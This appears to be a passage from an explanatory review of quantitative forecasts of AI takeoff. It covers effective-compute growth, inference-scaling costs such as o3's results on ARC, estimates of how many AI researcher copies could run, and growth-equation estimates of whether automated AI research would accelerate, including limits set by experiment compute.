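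Real automation could also come in sudden jumps separated by long pauses. Davidson gives some probability to such jumps but finds the specific arguments for them unconvincing. The record of AI in board games points instead to slower progress. AI took decades to go from the level of human beginners to that of champions in chess, Go and draughts, which casts doubt on the idea that it could automate most of the economy in a few years. He replies that investment in those games may have grown more slowly and that the programs did not help to improve themselves. The gap between a beginner and a champion is also much wider than the range of skill among people who are paid to do a job. He still regards the board game record as one of the best reasons to expect a slow takeoff.

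Finally, he assumed how investment would grow once investors recognized AI's potential. In *GATE*, an imaginary planner instead chooses investment to give people as much consumption as possible over time. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the model's best investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, compared with the $500 billion promised by OpenAI's Stargate project. Epoch AI took this as a sign that the world may be investing far too little. But the planner in the basic version of GATE knows the future perfectly, while investors have to risk their money without knowing whether full automation will come. The result is therefore better evidence of how valuable full automation would be than of how much anyone will spend.

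### Which assumptions have changed

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent researchers to test influential models of this kind against what happens. Crox had already done this for Davidson's model and found that effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original settings.

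Much of the error was in the estimate of software progress, as in Cotra's forecast. Like her, Davidson assumed slow algorithmic progress, although most measurements in particular fields showed efficiency doubling every one to two years. He called his assumption conservative and said that a faster rate would shorten takeoff. Astral Codex Ten notes that both forecasts were fairly accurate on spending and the price of computation.

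Crox also lowered the computation needed for AGI from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations. He estimated that the best AI of late 2024 had about 10²⁷ operations of effective compute and could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, then used Davidson's curve to calculate how much more compute full automation would need. The faster growth alone moved the estimated date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Adding the lower requirement moved it to late 2028, though Crox's estimate across several scenarios was around 2030. He chose the 2.5% figure largely by judgement and considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable.

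*AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) describes a newer model that estimates the requirement by extending the trend in the length of coding tasks AI can complete, rather than by starting from the brain.

Faster growth makes takeoff both earlier and shorter. If effective compute grew twelvefold a year, it would cross a 10,000-fold gap in less than four years even if AI did none of the research, compared with 8 to 12 years in Davidson's calculations. But Crox doubts that spending can keep rising at the same rate much beyond 2030, when the largest companies would each need to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the next generation of datacentres.

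None of this newer evidence measures the gap itself. Crox kept Davidson's estimate of the gap and used it to calculate the new requirement for AGI, so if the true gap is wider, the forecast date of AGI is too early and the forecast takeoff is too short. The best test would be to track how much of AI research and other work successive models can do as their effective compute grows.

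## From late 2024: models that need more computing for each task

Davidson and devrandom assumed that a copy would match a person while writing 10 to 40 tokens a second. Reasoning models made this assumption doubtful. Such a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, so it may produce thousands of tokens to reach a one-line answer. OpenAI announced the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. A chart that Toby Ord reproduces in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) shows that o1's score on a hard mathematics test rose as OpenAI gave the model more reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and also as the finished model used more computing on each problem.

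Inference scaling means raising a model's ability by using more computing for each answer. It increases c in the ratio N = C / c, where c is the computing that one copy needs to do a person's work. If the first AGI must write a hundred times as much as earlier estimates assumed to reach human level, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies.

### The cost of o3's answers

In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI, try a preview of its next reasoning model, o3. The test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another and has to work out the rule. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results on 100 unpublished puzzles at two settings:

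| | Cheap setting | Expensive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Estimated price per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

Using about 172 times as much computing roughly halved the share of puzzles that o3 got wrong. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle, and o3 cost about five times that at the lower computing setting and 900 times that at the higher one.

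The prices are rough estimates. OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by the price of a similar model. When it used a more expensive model's price, the estimate for the expensive setting rose to about $30,000 per task, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*. The token counts are more reliable. Ord calculated that o3 wrote about 43 million words per puzzle at that setting, nearly the length of the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

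More tokens don't help every model this much. ARC Prize argued that GPT-4 could not have reached these scores with any amount of extra computing. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview, and The Decoder reported that it scored only 53% at its medium setting.

Reasoning has since become far cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. A model in the o3 series, released in January 2025, could do it for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did it for $0.0004, about 725 times less. If the price of solving ARC puzzles had fallen equally fast, the preview's lower score would now cost about 4 cents a puzzle and its higher score about $6. But prices fall at different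 rates on different tests, so these ARC figures are only illustrations.

### Fewer copies at a higher price

Ord argues that inference scaling reduces the hardware surplus. If a developer reaches human level by giving each copy a hundred times as much computing instead of training a bigger model, it can run tens of thousands of copies rather than the millions Amodei expected.

The owner could also keep the same number of copies and let each one work a hundred times more slowly, which would slow Amodei's fast copies to human speed or below. Either way, the same chips would do a hundredth as much work each day.

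Cost matters to Ord's argument too. If a human-level AI costs much less than a person's wages, its owner can hire it out at a large profit, buy more chips and run more copies. If it costs more than a person, that cycle can't start. Ord suggests that researchers and governments might have a period to study human-level AI while it was still too expensive to change the economy much.

The argument depends on when developers use the extra computing. They can also use it during training, by having a model think at length about many problems and then training a new model on the best results. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on the output of many runs of o1. The new model learns to produce in a few steps what the old one needed many steps to produce, so developers run the long reasoning once instead of every time a copy needs it. Developers can then repeat the process with the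 new model, a method called iterated distillation and amplification. Ord thinks this could bring AGI sooner. It would also leave more computing for running copies, because much of the long reasoning would happen before the model was finished.

### Swapping running costs for training costs

A developer can partly choose how much its AI costs to run. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that ten times as much inference on a task improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times as much computing in training. The gains often level off after inference has grown by a few factors of ten.

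Epoch AI has used this kind of trade-off to argue that developers do best by spending comparable amounts on training and on inference, which means running the model. Suppose a company could reach some level of ability by spending $1 billion on training and $100 billion on inference over the model's lifetime. If spending ten times as much on training makes up for a tenfold cut in inference, the company could get the same work by spending $10 billion on each, for a total of $20 billion rather than $101 billion. If spending only three times as much on training makes up for that cut, the company's cheapest option is to spend about half as much on inference as on training.

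Actual spending roughly fits this. According to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), about 44% of OpenAI's computing went to inference and the rest to training and experiments.

This limits how long Ord's expensive AGI would stay expensive. For a single demonstration, a company could reasonably train a smaller model and run it for a very long time. But a company that wanted millions of copies to work for a year would save a lot of money by training a better model that needed less computing for each task. That training would take months, and it would only work if more training still improved the model. Ord wrote that models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest practical gains, possibly because developers were running out of good text to train them on.

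### Counting from tokens a day

The training-cluster formula says little about a company whose chips do several jobs and whose models write very different amounts on different tasks. A newer method starts from the company's inference capacity:

number of workers = tokens the company can generate a day / tokens needed to do one person's daily work

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) apply this to AI researchers. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. For the work of one researcher, they use 500,000 tokens, the average that models wrote in runs of up to eight hours on a test of AI research tasks. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction in the tokens per researcher, so their range is 2 million to 200 million.

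Their method follows Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of how many people's work OpenAI's chips could do on tasks that AI had already mastered. Epoch AI calculated daily tokens in two ways. First, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for inference, enough to generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day with GPT-5, its main model at the time. Second, ChatGPT users received about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for business customers, that makes 20 trillion tokens. Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion.

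It also used two methods to estimate how many tokens equal a person's working day. The first is based on the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which gives 240,000 tokens in eight hours. The second is based on GPT-5, which used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full day.

| Estimate | Tokens generated a day | Tokens for one person's day | Workers |
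|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from the speed of human thought | 19 trillion | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, from software tasks | 19 trillion | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 million to 24 million |
| Chan and colleagues, from AI research tasks | 10 trillion | 500,000 | 20 million |

Combining its two methods, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Chan and colleagues' central figure is about three times as high but well inside that interval. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because both estimates use the same method and similar figures for OpenAI's capacity.

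Both also count all the chips that OpenAI uses for inference, most of which are serving customers. If OpenAI gave a fifth of them to research, Chan and colleagues' 20 million would become 4 million. That would still be far more than the human workforce. Epoch AI put the total number of employees at the leading AI companies at about 10,000, not all of them researchers.

### If expert-level AI needs more tokens

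Chan and colleagues state that their estimate assumes expert-level AI will need about as much computing to run as today's systems. This assumption is the weakest part of the calculation. Their token count comes from a test that first appeared in November 2024, when models were much less capable and wrote less. The count also measures how much those models wrote during a day-long task, which may be far less than they would have needed to match an expert.

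Suppose an expert-level AI needs a thousand times as many tokens, or 5 × 10⁸ for a researcher's daily work. OpenAI's 10¹³ tokens a day would then support 20,000 AI researchers instead of 20 million. That is still twice the staff of all the leading companies, but if only a fifth of the chips were available, they could run only 4,000. A company with thousands of human researchers might then roughly double its research staff, a much smaller increase than the original argument assumed.

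A thousandfold increase is plausible. To attempt 50 ARC puzzles, o3 needed about 17 million tokens at its low-compute setting and 2.9 billion at its high-compute setting. If a person can solve that many in a working day, OpenAI's 10 trillion tokens a day would be enough to do the work of about 600,000 people at the low setting, but only about 3,500 at the high one. However, those puzzles were unusually hard for AI, and making 1,024 attempts at each was a wasteful way to raise the score.

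AI that used a thousand times as many tokens would also cost more than people. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of a software engineer's debugging for $1 to $10, while the engineer might earn $50 to $100. A thousandfold increase would raise the AI's cost for the same work to between $1,000 and $10,000. Few businesses would pay that for ordinary work, but an AI company might pay it for research that could give it a lead over its rivals.

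Not every part of a researcher's job would need so much computing. Ord points out that users can apply a thousand times more computing to a hard mathematics problem than to an easy one, whereas a larger model uses more computing on every task. If 1% of a researcher's work needed a thousand times as many tokens and the rest needed no more than today, the average would rise about elevenfold. OpenAI could then run the equivalent of 1.8 million researchers. The size of the surplus therefore depends heavily on how much of AI research is hard for AI, which nobody has measured well.

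Ord also notes that long reasoning helps most when someone can check the answer objectively. AI researchers can check much of their work this way, for example by running new code to see whether it is faster. But they have no such test for which idea deserves a month of work, so longer reasoning may do little to improve that choice.

### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

The number of copies rises again as the same ability becomes cheaper to run. Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price of a given score fell about 13-fold a year. The rate of decline was highest just after a score was first reached, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The high initial rate supports the case for a surplus, because the first AGI would be at this early stage.

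Prices fall much more slowly by other measures. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that list prices fell 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold, when a model's ability, speed and other features are held constant. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about half each year. That estimate changes a great deal when Zhu leaves out tests whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data.

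The differences partly reflect what each study measures. Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while the other two follow prices across the market. A company running its own AI researchers would also want the cheapest model that can do the job, which makes Roodman and Bye's figure more relevant. But a small model can do well on exam questions and still be poor at a week-long project. One of their readers commented that real work also involves failed attempts, checking and human approval, and expected the price of such work to fall much more slowly.

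Zhu's results support that reader. The price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling in the period Zhu could measure, because the number of tokens reasoning models used grew faster than the price per token fell. This is the best evidence against a quick return of the surplus, although the period was short.

Prices can also fall without any drop in the cost of running a model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the price per token of reasoning models fell from 83 times that of ordinary models to about half within two quarters, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap R1 model. Such a sudden drop probably came largely from competition cutting profit margins. A developer running its own model never paid those margins, so cutting them didn't let it run more copies.

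If the first AGI needs a thousand times as much computing as Chan and colleagues assume, these rates imply very different waits before it costs as little as they assume:

| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 75-fold | Roodman and Bye, newly reached scores | 1.6 years |
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye, average | 2.7 years |
| 4.7-fold | Roodman and Bye, two years after a score is reached | 4.5 years |
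| 3.4-fold | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 5.6 years |
| 2.1-fold | Zhu, per token | 9.5 years |

These savings come mostly from new models. Both Zhu and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* find that a model's price changes little after its release. The owner of an expensive AGI would therefore probably have to train a cheaper successor, and would have fewer chips for running copies during the training.

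### A delayed surplus

Companies would also be adding chips during the wait. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Newer chips are especially good at inference. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At 4.6-fold a year, a thousandfold increase would take about four and a half years, even if AGI became no more efficient.

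Better algorithms would shorten this time. A reply to Ord, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, puts their contribution at about threefold a year. If the computing needed to run an AGI fell at that rate while capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, the number of copies would rise almost 14-fold a year, and the thousandfold gap would close in about two years and eight months.

Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026) estimates that the chips made across the industry from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of copies of today's best models. The estimate is based on forecasts of the supply of memory, the scarcest component. Running nonstop, these copies would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. If an AGI needed a thousand times as much computing, the same chips could still run enough copies to match the hours of 140,000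 to 700,000 employees. But the chips will belong to many companies, and delays in building data centres could leave some of them unused.

The first AGI copies could work on reducing the computing that each copy needs. Even 20,000 of them would be a large research department by today's standards, and if they found a way to do the same work with a tenth of the tokens, the same chips could run 200,000. The delay would then be shorter than current trends suggest, unless experiments took up most of the chips.

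Inference scaling could also make takeoff longer without delaying superintelligence. Suppose that bigger training runs alone would have produced an AGI in 2032 that is cheap to run, but long reasoning lets developers build one in 2029 that is expensive to run. If the cheap version still arrives in 2032, the hardware surplus comes at the same time as it would have without long reasoning. Takeoff is up to three years longer because AGI came three years earlier. Superintelligence may even come sooner, since the expensive copies could help with research in the meantime.

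## From 2025: whether software research alone could keep accelerating

Thousands or millions of copies of the first AGI could start on AI research as soon as they were running, and the extra labour would speed up progress at once. After that, the pace depends on whether each software improvement makes the next one come sooner. Most work on this question holds the number of chips fixed, because new chip factories take years to build.

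In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) introduce the problem with an imaginary AGI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AGIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two AGIs need three months to write six papers, and four AGIs need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows even though the number of AGIs keeps doubling.

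Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, so infinitely many would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates in the second because the work needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the workforce.

### The growth equation

Economists describe the same process with an equation, which Chan and colleagues apply to AI:

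dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but if λ is 0.5, progress becomes only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. When λ is 1, each doubling of A takes 2^β times as much work as the one before.

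Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

This resembles Bostrom's formula, with E^λ as optimization power and A^β as recalcitrance. But researchers can at least try to measure A and E, for example by the computation needed to reach a given test score and the number of people working on the problem.

Under full automation, AI supplies the research labour. If better software halves the computing that each copy needs, the same chips run twice as many copies, so E is proportional to A. Developers might instead use better software to train a more capable AI, without increasing the number of copies. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the gain in ability is worth a proportional increase in researchers, which they acknowledge is questionable. In either case E = kA, where k is a constant, and

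growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. The returns to research effort are the ratio of the two:

r = λ/β

Researchers use the ratio r because they can estimate it from past growth rates. If software and research labour have both grown at steady rates, E^λ must have grown as fast as A^β, so r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of labour. For example, if software efficiency doubled every nine months and the number of researchers doubled every year, r would be 12/9, or about 1.3.

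The human population once behaved like a system with r above 1. More people produced more food and had more ideas about how to farm. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates that the population took roughly 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, and that the next four doublings took roughly 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Population growth has slowed since, and r for AI software must also fall eventually, because no program can be infinitely efficient.

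### A tenfold acceleration in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates from three fields of AI. These values give an r of about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate of how fast software progress alone has recently been making training more efficient. The pace has to rise tenfold before a year's progress at today's rate takes about five weeks. This takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine:

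4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

If the pattern continued, the equation would give infinitely good software about two months later. That is impossible, so r would have to fall or some other limit would have to slow progress first.

The 17 months also depend on the sizes of λ and β, not just on r. If both were half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months. The example's value of λ is hard to believe, since it implies that ten times as many researchers would make progress 25 times as fast. Most economists expect extra researchers to duplicate some of one another's work, which would put λ below 1.

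When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If λ is 0.6 and β is 1, r is 0.6 and each doubling takes about 32% longer. From the same starting pace, nine doublings would take 13 years, and the last would take more than three.

### How a hardware surplus changes the pace

The 17-month example includes no hardware surplus. Progress starts at the pace human researchers had already reached, as if on its first day the AI workforce did only as much work as the people it replaced.

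Suppose instead that research labour suddenly rises m-fold. Software quality is the same as it was the day before, so by the equation the pace of progress rises by a factor of m^λ, provided nothing else holds it back. After that, r determines whether the pace keeps rising or fades. The following figures are only an illustration. They assume that λ is 0.6 and that software was doubling every 4.5 months before automation:

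| r | Research labour after automation | First doubling | Nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | unchanged | 4.5 months | 2 years |
| 0.6 | unchanged | 4.5 months | 13 years |
| 1.5 | 100 times as much | 9 days | 7 weeks |
| 0.6 | 100 times as much | 9 days | 10 months |

Nine doublings take less time with a large surplus and r below 1 than with no surplus and r well above 1. In the last row, progress slows from the start and is back to its old pace after ten doublings, which take only 13 months and make software a thousand times better.

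The size of m is as uncertain as the number of copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers. If that is right and the leading companies together employ about 10,000 people, m is about 2,000 and progress would initially be almost 100 times as fast. If each copy needed so much computing that automation only doubled the research staff, progress would be about 1.5 times as fast, and whether takeoff was fast would depend much more on r.

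These examples keep the number of chips fixed. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* instead assumes that computing power keeps growing at a steady rate after automation. Software progress also speeds up under that assumption, even without a self-sustaining explosion.

### Estimating r from the past

Eth and Davidson started with image recognition, where Epoch AI had the best data. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months. Epoch AI measured research labour by the number of people publishing papers in the field. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4.

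Its estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources), 1.6 for how much training data game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson concluded that r was probably above 1, but most of this software is very different from modern language models.

Eth and Davidson also calculated how quickly software would improve at different values of r if AGI's first doubling of software took a month. With r at 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. With r at 0.7, they would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would still improve about 30-fold in slightly less than a year. They thought AI might already be improving roughly that fast from better software and more computing power combined.

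Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, began with the same estimate of 1.4 and adjusted it for differences between the historical data and a world of AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
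| The data omit improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get ever larger computers to exploit | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

They treated any value of r from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible, which gives about a 60% chance that r is above 1. Their final figure is close to their starting one only because large corrections in opposite directions nearly cancel.

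The first correction matters most. Davidson and Houlden asked how many times the number of copies of an AI would have to double to be as useful as training it with twice as much effective compute. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose two. If the right answer were one, every later figure in the table would be half as large and r would be 0.6.

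*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025, for Epoch AI) gives new estimates for three fields, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. The central estimate was 1.26 for computer vision (90% interval 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21). Reinforcement learning had the widest interval, from 0.38 to 2.71. Chan and colleagues' 17-month example uses averages from these estimates.

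Only the language model interval lies entirely above 1. That is evidence for an explosion, since the first AGI will probably be built on language models. But the interval covers only uncertainty within the equation, not the possibility that the equation or the data measure the wrong thing.

Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing instead of by papers. Their growth figures give an r just under 1. They then assumed that AI labour grows while computing for experiments stays fixed, and that labour accounts for a third of research output. This divides every estimate by three, which puts them all below 1. How far labour can replace experiments is disputed. Whitfill and Wu (2025) got conflicting answers from two versions of their model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

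### Why these estimates could be wrong

Computing power grew quickly throughout the years these estimates cover, so some of the apparent progress in software may have come from bigger computers. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which makes training much more efficient on large computers but helps relatively little on small ones. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers might not have discovered it, or might have judged it useless. Crediting the whole gain to their research would therefore make the estimate of r too high.

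Image recognition gives some idea of how large the error could be. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every nine months, but OpenAI measured progress at one fixed level of performance and found a doubling time of 16 months. Davidson and Houlden use the ratio between these figures to correct for ever larger computers.

Counting authors or papers is also a poor way to measure research labour. Ho and Whitfill note that language models use residual connections, which pass information past some of a network's layers, and that this idea owes much to computer vision. Counting only papers on language would therefore miss some of the relevant work, while counting every paper on computer vision would include much that had nothing to do with language models.

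Leaving out a field biases the estimate of r only if that field grew at a different rate from the ones included. Ho and Whitfill think academic research probably grew more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, an estimate based only on companies overstates how fast total effort grew and underestimates r.

Most of the estimates also omit post-training, the work developers do on a model after its main training run, such as teaching it to follow instructions or use tools. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single such improvement often raised performance on particular tasks by the same amount as a fivefold increase in training computation, and occasionally by the same amount as a 100-fold increase. Including these improvements should raise r, but only if developers keep finding new ones, because a single fivefold gain is worth just over two doublings and then stops contributing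 to growth.

Extending the equation so far beyond past experience is also a problem, because economists developed it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers it would allow any amount of progress in five minutes.

### How large the acceleration could be

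Davidson and Houlden used their range for r to simulate what happens after AI takes over all AI research. They assumed a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, but they expected progress to speed up by far less.

In Davidson and Houlden's equation, experiments and labour matter equally, and λ is 0.6. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Making each of them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Together, these changes make progress about 15 times as fast. Surveys of AI researchers implied factors of 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

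They also had to estimate how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They assumed that training the first such AI would take 10²⁸ operations, compared with about 10²⁴ for everything a human brain does while growing up. Matching the brain would therefore make training 10,000 times more efficient. The brain itself may be far from the limit, because people have perhaps 10¹⁴ connections between neurons but get only about a billion seconds of experience in 30 years. By DeepMind's rule for balancing a model's size and data, that is far too little experience for a brain of that size. Davidson and Houlden estimated that efficiency could improve by a further 6 to 16 factors of ten, and called this a massive uncertainty.

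Their simulations gave about a 60% chance that AI would make at least three years of progress, at recent rates, within one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make at least ten. They attribute half of recent progress to software and hold computing power fixed, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. In the three years before their paper, AI went from the original ChatGPT to o3. A similar advance starting from expert-level AI could well produce AI far better than people in many fields.

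The feedback loop contributes surprisingly little to the median forecast. With each input at its median value, the forecast's equations make the first doubling of software take about 11 days instead of three months. The pace then rises by only about 15% before r falls below 1, after about seven doublings. Software doubles about 24 times in the first year, compared with 32 times if the pace had stayed at its initial level.

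Most of the acceleration in the median case therefore comes from the initial jump in labour, which a hardware surplus provides. A higher r matters more for the extreme outcomes. Davidson and Houlden thought ten years of progress in one year would require r to stay high for a long time and software to have room for more than ten orders of magnitude of improvement.

### More copies or better ones

The growth equation treats a better AI as equivalent to a larger number of worse ones. In October 2026, Tadepalli objected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that running more copies of an AI won't help with a task that is beyond it. Tadepalli's example was that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

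Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work a given amount of computing produces on those tasks. A software explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the AI copies finish their own tasks quickly and then wait for people to finish the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour must cover more and more tasks.

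Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides its growth rate by that of research staff. The computing needed for a fixed level of performance has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, and the staff of leading AI companies has been growing about 2.4-fold a year. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, so the ratio is 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses time horizons, which were developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes in half of its attempts. Since 2023 the longest time horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling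 automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

The tasks that AI can't do limit research in much the same way as in Davidson's 2023 model. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort shrinks the human share of the work about 2.5-fold, which raises this limit about 11-fold. The limit would only have to double for progress to keep up. An 11-fold rise is about 3.45 doublings, so the capability version of r is 3.45.

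Both central estimates are above 1, though the one for efficiency is only slightly above. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges meant to cover the published evidence, and 49% of them produced an explosion. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on how he chose the ranges.

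The rate at which AI becomes more efficient accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. None of the combinations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Published price trends are consistent with either outcome. Zhu found that the price per token halves each year, which would give an efficiency ratio of about 0.8. Roodman and Bye found a 13-fold yearly fall, which would give about 3. Both price trends include cheaper hardware and changes in profit margins, so neither measures software efficiency directly.

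Tadepalli's capability estimate matters mainly before AGI. Once AI can do every research task, people no longer slow the work down, and the outcome depends on efficiency. His model also treats AI that does a task better than any person as only more efficient at it. An AI with much better judgement about which ideas to pursue might contribute far more than the model allows for, especially if the company could test only a few of them.

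## From 2025: limits set by experiments, training time and chips

Experiment compute is the computing that a company uses to test research ideas, mostly by training trial models. A million AI researchers would have to share the experiment compute that a few thousand people share now, and running those AI researchers would also take up chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, while final training runs took 10%. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the shortage of experiment compute one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

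### How far researchers can replace experiments

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose wages double relative to the price of computing. If companies respond by using twice as much computing per researcher, σ is 1. If they use four times as much, σ is 2. If they change nothing, because each researcher needs a fixed amount, σ is 0.

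The table shows how much research effort rises when a company hires more researchers without adding experiment compute. Labour and experiments matter equally at the start.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | A million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times the effort | 266 times | 250,000 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no gain | no gain | no gain |

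When σ is below 1, adding researchers can speed up progress only up to a limit. Whitfill and Wu work out the conditions for a software explosion with a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research output must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. In that case human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

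Ege Erdil and others at Epoch AI have argued on these grounds that a software-driven acceleration would last only until experiments held it back. How soon that happens depends on how high the ceiling is, which depends on how scarce researchers are to begin with. Someone in a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher could conclude from the third row of the table that adding any number of colleagues would at most double the pace of research. They would be wrong to assume that labour and experiments mattered equally when labour was so scarce.

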